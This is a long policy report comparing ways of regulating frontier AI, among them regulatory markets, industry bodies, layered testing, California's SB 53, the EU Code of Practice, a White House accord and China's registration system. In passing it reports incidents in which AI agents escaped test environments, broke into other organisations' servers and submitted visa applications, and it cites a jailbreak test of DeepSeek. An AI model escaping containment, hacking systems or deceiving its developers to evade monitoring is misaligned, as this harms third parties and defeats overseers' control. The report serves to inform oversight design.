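A developer under such a rule would have to identify what its model might do wrong, choose tests and safeguards, and revise the plan whenever the model changed. This uses the developer's knowledge well, but a company can write an impressive plan and ignore it, or write a bad one that officials fail to question. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, American officials had approved a BP spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses among the local wildlife and named as an adviser a scientist who had died in 2005.

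Defenders of the approach can reply that officials should test a company's plan as well as read it, for example by staging an escape drill and timing the company's response. Officials then need the power to act on the result. When a Texas beef plant repeatedly failed *Salmonella* tests, the Department of Agriculture tried to close it by withdrawing its inspectors. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not let the department do this based on those tests. A law on AI would therefore have to specify what the regulator may do when a company follows its plan and the model still fails.

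### Private regulators that compete for clients

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, which would move the detailed work of regulation to a new industry of private regulators. The government would first choose an outcome. It could be a number, such as the share of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. A private regulator would get a licence by demonstrating that its methods achieve the outcome. Every company covered by the law would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

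The private regulator could write rules, monitor its clients and penalise them. Hadfield and Clark also expect it to invent new tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI handled them. A regulator with a cheaper or more accurate tool would win clients, so it has a reason to invest in developing one. It could also hold licences in several countries, each of which might set its own outcomes. This would help small countries that cannot afford an expert agency, though it would not help them regulate models that nobody sells there.

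Companies might choose whichever regulator demands the least of them. The government can guard against this by auditing the regulators and withdrawing the licences of lax ones. But if it judges them by outcomes, as the design intends, those outcomes must occur often enough to measure. A bank processes millions of payments, so the government could soon identify a poor regulator from the fraud figures.

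A government could not reliably judge licensed regulators by their results when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a strict regulator keeps each client's chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent a year, while a lax one allows 1 percent. If each has ten clients, the strict regulator has a 95 percent chance of five years without a disaster, and the lax one still has a 61 percent chance. A government that waits for results would often renew the lax regulator's licence. It could inspect the regulators' methods instead, but it would then need much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

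Hadfield and Clark themselves do not expect regulatory markets to suit every case. The market also needs enough clients that a private regulator can survive losing one. Thousands of banks, hospitals and employers use AI, but very few companies build frontier models, so the design looks more promising for deployers than for frontier developers.

Europe's rules for medical devices are a partial precedent. Governments approve private certifiers, and the manufacturer of a riskier device chooses one and pays it. The certifiers apply European rules rather than writing their own, so they have less to compete over than the private regulators Hadfield and Clark propose. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. After the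 fraud came to light in 2010, the EU introduced unannounced visits and stricter checks on the certifiers.

### An industry body under a public supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms must join and pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

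The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security is involved. The body would update its tests, perhaps quarterly, and eventually build tests that developers cannot see in advance, so that they cannot train a model to pass them. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers, who might not be able to agree to one lawfully on their own.

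Thomas, a law graduate who had proposed such a body in April, adds the rules that would determine how well it works. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, as they do by 12 to 10 at FINRA. The body would write the rules, which would take effect only with the supervising agency's approval. If the body failed to write a rule the agency requested, the agency could write its own. The body's staff would examine a developer's work from the choice of training data onwards, including models meant only for internal use. The body could order extra tests for minor problems, while the agency would handle large fines and suspensions. A developer could appeal to the board, then the agency and finally a federal court.

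Supervised industry bodies are appealing in large part because they can pay for talent. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies pay. He acknowledges that an agency with a special exemption could do the same work. However, Congress has repeatedly created supervised industry bodies and has never given a direct regulator all the freedoms these bodies have.

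Experience in other industries suggests that a public supervisor is essential. Reliability standards for North American electricity companies were once voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people without power, and the official inquiry found that companies had violated several of the standards. Congress responded in 2005 by making such standards binding under federal supervision. In nuclear power, an industry institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company changed its management only after the federal regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

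FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities disputes, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

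The most serious worry is that a body funded by the industry will protect the industry. Thomas answers that each developer wants strict enforcement against its rivals and that the agency could punish the body for neglecting its duties. He would also collect the money from companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* goes further and would bar industry money from funding the work of defining what "safe" means. Companies would pay only for shared testing equipment.

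These measures would help, but an AI body would still have far fewer members than its counterpart in finance. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one with little effect on the organization. An AI body with five or six members could hardly expel any of them, and two or three acting together would dominate its industry seats. Some companies that supply computing power, such as Google, also build frontier models. The independent members and the supervising agency would therefore need to be stronger than they are in finance.

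After a draft White House order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The authority would write standards for testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet published its enforcement powers, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the organisers have not settled how the authority would share testing with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that some people in the industry fear the authority will shut out developers of open models.

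Without a public supervisor, companies would hold every role in the table. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has said he understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants a clear plan for making it mandatory. The blackout supports his view, because the electricity industry had operated for decades under well-known but voluntary standards.

### Testing by company, outsider and government

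On 8 December 2026, Microsoft proposed a mandatory system in *AI Safety Can’t Wait*. Companies would test their own models, qualified outsiders would assess them independently, and governments would test for the most consequential risks. Riskier models would receive more outside scrutiny. Government tests before release would be compulsory only for models at the true frontier, where abilities may be new and the risks least understood.

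Governments lack some of the information that companies have, but they can also contribute some knowledge that no company has. A company testing whether its model can help build a weapon may not know which of the model's answers are dangerous, because the facts needed to judge them are secret. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (May 2026) argued that tests for national security depend on expertise found only in bodies such as CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the agencies they work with.

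The December paper also proposes legislation that authorises increasingly severe measures before anyone needs them. A government could begin by demanding more information or tests, then attach conditions to a model's use, and eventually restrict the developer's access to computing power. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, officials would be able to halt frontier releases by mid-2027. Microsoft also wants the law to make cloud providers check who is using advanced models, as Giella (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*. As a large cloud provider, Microsoft would bear some of the burden, which makes its support more credible than a general call for regulation.

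Tests by three teams are much better than one test only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each test misses a dangerous ability 20 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss it in 0.8 percent of cases. If the teams use the same questions, all three tests may miss it in the same cases, leaving the rate at 20 percent. Each team may also work less carefully because it trusts the others. Something similar happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, when the US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees.

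Governments can reduce this problem by writing their own tests, keeping them secret and using data that companies do not have. Outside assessors could also ask a different question, such as what happens when real users or teams of agents use the model. Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models. Rivals would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and they would learn about a competitor's product before its release.

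Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, channels for reporting failed tests, a duty to fix the faults, and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. Microsoft's plan includes a version of most of these, but it depends on the government being able to recruit enough skilled testers. An understaffed agency would either delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

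### What companies must report, and to whom

All five designs fail if the people who can act do not hear about a danger in time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive which information. Companies would share details of how they train their models, including planned training runs, only with the government, because competitors could profit from them. Companies would report safety test results, dangerous abilities, harmful incidents and safeguards to the government, other developers and independent experts. The experts would advise officials in fields where the government lacks knowledge.

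Reports would also cover near misses, in which something went wrong but caused no harm. If an agent escaped one layer of containment but was stopped by the next, for example, other developers with similar containment would want to know. The public databases of AI incidents in 2024 left out such cases.

A company that reports its own faults helps rivals that may report nothing. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose sharing reports only with developers that contribute their own. This gives a company a reason to join, but a weak one if it believes it is far ahead and has little to learn from its competitors. The researchers also acknowledge that the line between safety information and commercial information is unclear. For example, a new way of training a model to behave is both a safeguard and part of building a better product.

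Officials who receive the reports must be able to keep them secret, understand them, act on them and remain impartial. Few agencies can do all four, so Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different reports to different bodies. For example, reports about hacking risks would go to a cybersecurity agency.

Companies may report fewer problems if they expect a fine for each one. American aviation deals with this by separating reporting from punishment. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names from the reports. The aviation authority generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Microsoft proposes a similar separation for AI, with compulsory reporting of defined critical incidents and a protected channel for reporting near misses and warning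 signs.

### One dangerous test result under two designs

Imagine a developer plans to release a model in 40 days. An internal test shows that the model can break into the software that controls hospital drug pumps, using a flaw that nobody knew about. The developer already lets its engineers use the model. A rival is building a model of similar ability and has not run this test.

The table shows what happens to the result under the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's standards body and under Microsoft's compulsory layered testing. To keep the comparison fair, it assumes that in both cases outsiders receive the model 30 days before release and find the flaw within five days.

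| Day | Voluntary standards body | Layered testing with compulsory government tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the developer knows | Only the developer knows |
| 10 | The body receives the model, if the developer volunteers it | An outside assessor and government testers receive the model |
| 15 | The body finds the flaw and consults federal agencies | Both teams find the flaw, and government testers recognise the same software in other critical equipment |
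| 16 | The body asks the developer to wait, and somebody warns the software's maker | The government forbids the release and warns the software's maker |
| 40 | The developer may release the model anyway | The developer may release the model only if it has met the government's conditions |

The clearest difference is that the government can stop the release. Most of that difference would disappear if Hassabis's tests became mandatory, as he intends, because a model that failed them could not enter the American market.

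In both cases, though, outsiders know nothing for more than two weeks while the developer's engineers use the model every day. Both designs time the review by the planned release, so a developer that kept the model for itself might never trigger one. The Medicare breach also came from an internal run. Thomas would partly close this gap by requiring models for internal use to pass tests, and by giving safety officers inside each company a committee that can alert the body's board directly. A worried officer could then report a concern on the first day.

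Microsoft's reporting channels could also deliver the news sooner, depending on how the law defines a critical incident. A successful test has harmed nobody, so the developer might classify it as a warning sign and decide that reporting it can wait. Under the framework of Kolt and colleagues, companies would report evidence of a dangerous ability whatever they plan to do with the model. If the law required such reports within a day, the government could warn the maker of the pump software on day 1 or 2 under either design. If the rival shares its own results, it would learn that it should run the same test, and it would not need to see the details of the attack.

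## How are today's shared arrangements working?

Under California's current law, a developer that found the flaw in the hospital pumps would probably not have to warn anyone within a day. It might report the model's hacking ability in its next summary of risks from internal use, which could be three months away. Yet California has one of the few binding laws on frontier AI. Like the EU, the White House and China, it leaves much of the detailed work to the companies.

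| Arrangement | In effect since | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Each company, in its own published framework | The company, while the state reviews incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Independent experts, after consulting industry and others | The company, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | For breaking the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
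| White House accord | September 2026 | Each company | An internal team, a hired auditor and a committee of the board | None |
| China's registration system | August 2023 | A state-backed standards committee | The company, then the regulator | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

Checking whether companies follow these arrangements is much easier than finding out whether the arrangements make anyone safer. The fact that a company has published a safety policy doesn't show that the policy reduces accidents. To measure that effect, a researcher would need similar companies that had no such duty, and there are hardly any, because the same few developers operate in California, sell in Europe and signed the accord. By the time OpenAI described its 35-second halt switch in November, it was subject to California's law, had signed the EU's Code and the accord, and was recovering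 from its own accidents. Any of these could have prompted the switch.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier AI, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies then verify what the companies say. The disclosures are also meant to ease the evidence dilemma by helping legislators decide what further rules they need.

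Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, legislators dropped the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible. They also removed a provision letting the attorney general write further rules.

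The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its own internal use of a model. The state does not set the thresholds, but a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is close to management-based regulation, except that no official has to approve the plan.

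When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This second duty is unusual because it covers models before release, the stage at which the Medicare breach happened.

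Verification is the weaker half of "trust but verify." The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 does not give it a routine inspection programme. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that compliance will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough."

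Whistleblowers therefore matter a great deal, but the law protects only some of them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may not be protected. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

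The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine. Even so, the penalty alone would rarely make a costly safeguard worthwhile.

### What SB 53 missed

The law's first prominent test was the Hugging Face breach in July. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state decided the breach did not meet the threshold for a compulsory report. The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains how a company's agents can break into another company's servers without triggering it. The law lists four kinds of incident:

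- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

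Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed, but it requires both deception of the developer and a link to catastrophe. The definition can therefore exclude a near miss that would interest every other developer.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the breach had qualified, a report would have been due by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California, and the law would not have shortened the 54 days that may have passed before OpenAI noticed the breach.

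OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill might have caught more incidents, but nobody can know whether it would have prevented the hack.

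OpenAI's compliance with California's SB 53 is also in dispute. The Midas Project, the private watchdog group that raised the issue, says the company released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes this as a possible violation, and only the attorney general or a court can settle the question. Under SB 53, a missing assessment may be illegal, whereas Wang and colleagues could only give a company a zero for each voluntary White House commitment it had not documented.

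So far, companies have published frameworks under the law, at least one has been plausibly accused of not complying, and one incident clearly fell outside the law's scope. None of this measures safety. The risk summaries that companies send to the state would be more informative, but the law exempts them from public records requests. The exemption protects sensitive details but also prevents outsiders from judging what officials do with the summaries.

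### Open questions in California, New York and Illinois

Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step, but think its value depends on choices California still has to make. The state must decide how detailed a framework has to be, since a vague one is hard to violate and a very detailed one may be out of date within months. It must also decide which companies the rules should cover and how to sort incident reports so that officials notice the serious ones. The researchers want California to increase the supply of people who can evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

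Their report is sympathetic to the approach it assesses. Singer also helped lead the 2025 report that proposed the approach, and one of the later report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. These connections give them unusual knowledge of the law, but also make their description of the problems more persuasive than their overall approval.

Two other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since passed its own law. The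 free-market think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that all are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

A developer is likely to write one framework for all three states, so the strictest state's rules may determine what the developer does everywhere. Developers would then follow New York's shorter deadline in other states too, without any federal law. The laws' effects would also be hard to compare, because a developer would act much the same way in each state.

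### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice explains how companies can fulfil these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its long chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models have systemic risk.

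The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting but did not write the text. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, including Yoshua Bengio. From September 2024 they led four working groups and published three drafts, on which about a thousand participants, including companies, researchers and campaign groups, could comment. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began.

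This procedure was meant to get technical detail from industry without letting industry write the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that large model providers had much better access to the chairs than other participants did. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went far beyond the Act. Criticism from both sides makes it less likely that the companies simply captured the process, though it doesn't prove that the balance was right.

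About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the time the Act's duties began, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and a company has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs. But a signatory can point to the Code to show that it fulfils those duties, and the AI Office will concentrate on whether it is following the Code. A company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

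In the safety chapter, signatories promise to write a safety framework, assess each model before release, and send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must consider at least four dangers: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, except in cases such as when a company can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed. California's law only requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment.

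The Code also defines serious incidents more broadly than California's rules do. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. A breach like the one at Hugging Face seems much more likely to be reportable under the Code, since nobody has to be injured. However, the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and it is less clear how far the reporting duty covers incidents caused by an unreleased model in an internal run.

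The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an interface or its source code. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to new dangers. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

These powers began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. The Commission had said that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. Any AI Act investigation opened after August would probably still be under way, because European cases against large technology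 companies usually take years.

The signatures show that most leading developers preferred the Code to proving compliance in some other way, but not how much the companies changed, because several already had safety frameworks that the Code drew on. The AI Office can see the full reports on each model, but the public generally sees at most a summary, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether officials have ever rejected a company's argument or made it delay a release. Such a case would be much better evidence of the Code's effect than the number of signatures.

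### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which later announcements list under the name of its parent company, SpaceX. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls:

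1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

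The first layer responds to recent events. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to internal runs that a review tied to a product's release would miss.

The company or its contractors do all the checking. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or give them to the government. According to the text, the layers will nevertheless give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". A board committee can be a useful check if its members are independent and well informed, but its main duty is to the company, and the under-supply argument applies to it too.

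There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could respond. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which usually acts when a company breaks a public promise to consumers.

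State law could make some of the promises enforceable anyway. A large developer that wrote the accord's audits into its California framework would have to carry them out, because SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The state's attorney general might therefore take action against a developer that falsely announced a successful audit.

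### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred name for AI, has since supplied some. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

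An incident had already prompted the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned companies that late reports, weak fixes and attempts to avoid responsibility "will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes their plan for a system through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). This would cover many incidents that California's definition leaves out. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it is unclear what "will not be tolerated" means.

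On 3 December the six companies agreed to the following dates, according to a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
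| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The roadmaps must cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). These promises are better than most of the 2023 commitments because they are definite and outsiders can partly check them. Anyone can see in January whether a company has named an auditor and published a roadmap.

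But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined a single model. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an audit may confirm only that a company meets a low standard. The first evidence about safety would be an audit that found a serious fault, followed by proof that the company had fixed it. The accord does not guarantee that anyone outside the company would hear of either.

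At the same meeting, the task force and the companies said that recent advances in AI posed no immediate, widespread threat to data encryption. They may be right, but the statement shows how far the government depends on developers, because the companies whose models had raised the concern also helped to reassure the public about it.

Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do", and according to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. An advantage of a voluntary accord is speed. The companies' first deadlines came three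 months after signing, while the EU took more than four years to get from a proposed law to its first duties for general-purpose models.

Critics say the accord does nothing about incentives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection is strongest where safety is expensive. The accord requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor but not to delay a model, which would cost far more.

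### Federal legislation

No federal law takes the accord's place. Duball reports that when the companies signed the accord, Trump still opposed legislation and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment and fine those that did not at least $1 million a day.

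The executive branch has relied on voluntary access. An order Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies give national security agencies access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government cannot use this review to approve or block a launch.

Much of the debate in Washington has been over whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. If a challenge to California's SB 53 succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, the voluntary accord would be the main national arrangement left, and its promises would lose the support that the state law could give them.

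Courts may act before Congress does. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer fraud law over the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot avoid responsibility by saying its agents acted on their own. A ruling on that point could affect every developer's incentives.

### China's registration system

China's government has far more control over its companies than American or European authorities have over theirs, and it can make rules without the companies' agreement. It should therefore need developers' help less than other states do.

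Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. A company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and the assessment follows a standard that a state-backed technical committee published in 2024. A national standard based on that one took effect in November 2025. The national standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to be able to register.

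Besides the refusal thresholds that Hadfield and Clark describe, the standard contains instructions for checking a model's training data and answers. If more than 5 percent of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the company may not train on that source. Its staff must also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws 1,000 of them, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent.

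The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the service with its own questions before the national regulator decides. Officials can later inspect the service, require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms, issue warnings, or suspend the service. Other laws on data and cybersecurity provide for fines. The biggest penalty is being refused registration, because a company cannot lawfully launch without it.

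Even China relies on developers, for reasons similar to California's. Only the company has the training data, and the regulator could hardly read through it for each of the 346 services it had registered by the end of March 2025. But China depends on its developers for less than California does, because it sets the thresholds itself, repeats part of the testing and decides whether to allow a service before the public can use it. It still needs developers mainly for information and labour.

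The register is good evidence that many companies completed the process, but there is also evidence that others avoided it or broke the rules. The regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including mini-programs and agents, in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. That figure measures how active officials were but does not show how many harmful products remained.

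Whether the system has made anyone safer depends partly on what "safe" means. The standard's first risk category is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes criticism the government considers a threat to its power. Refusing to discuss such matters improves a chatbot's test score but doesn't make its users safer. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, but it contains much less on models that hack or escape control, which are covered mainly in a separate, non-binding government framework.

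Passing China's test of a service for the Chinese public is little evidence of how the same model behaves elsewhere. In September 2025 America's CAISI reported that the most secure model it had examined from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI is an agency of a rival government, and it ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, without the filters that surround the model in the registered chatbot. The result therefore does not show that DeepSeek failed China's test.

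The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A company would not have to register an agent in an internal training run, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

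## What goes wrong when companies and governments share the work?

California, the EU, the White House and China all leave part of the checking to the companies they oversee. American aviation has worked this way for decades, usually with excellent results. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when a regulator no longer fully understands what it approves.

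### How Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it has too few engineers to examine every part. It therefore lets some of the manufacturer's employees check on its behalf whether the design meets its rules. These employees know the aircraft well, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

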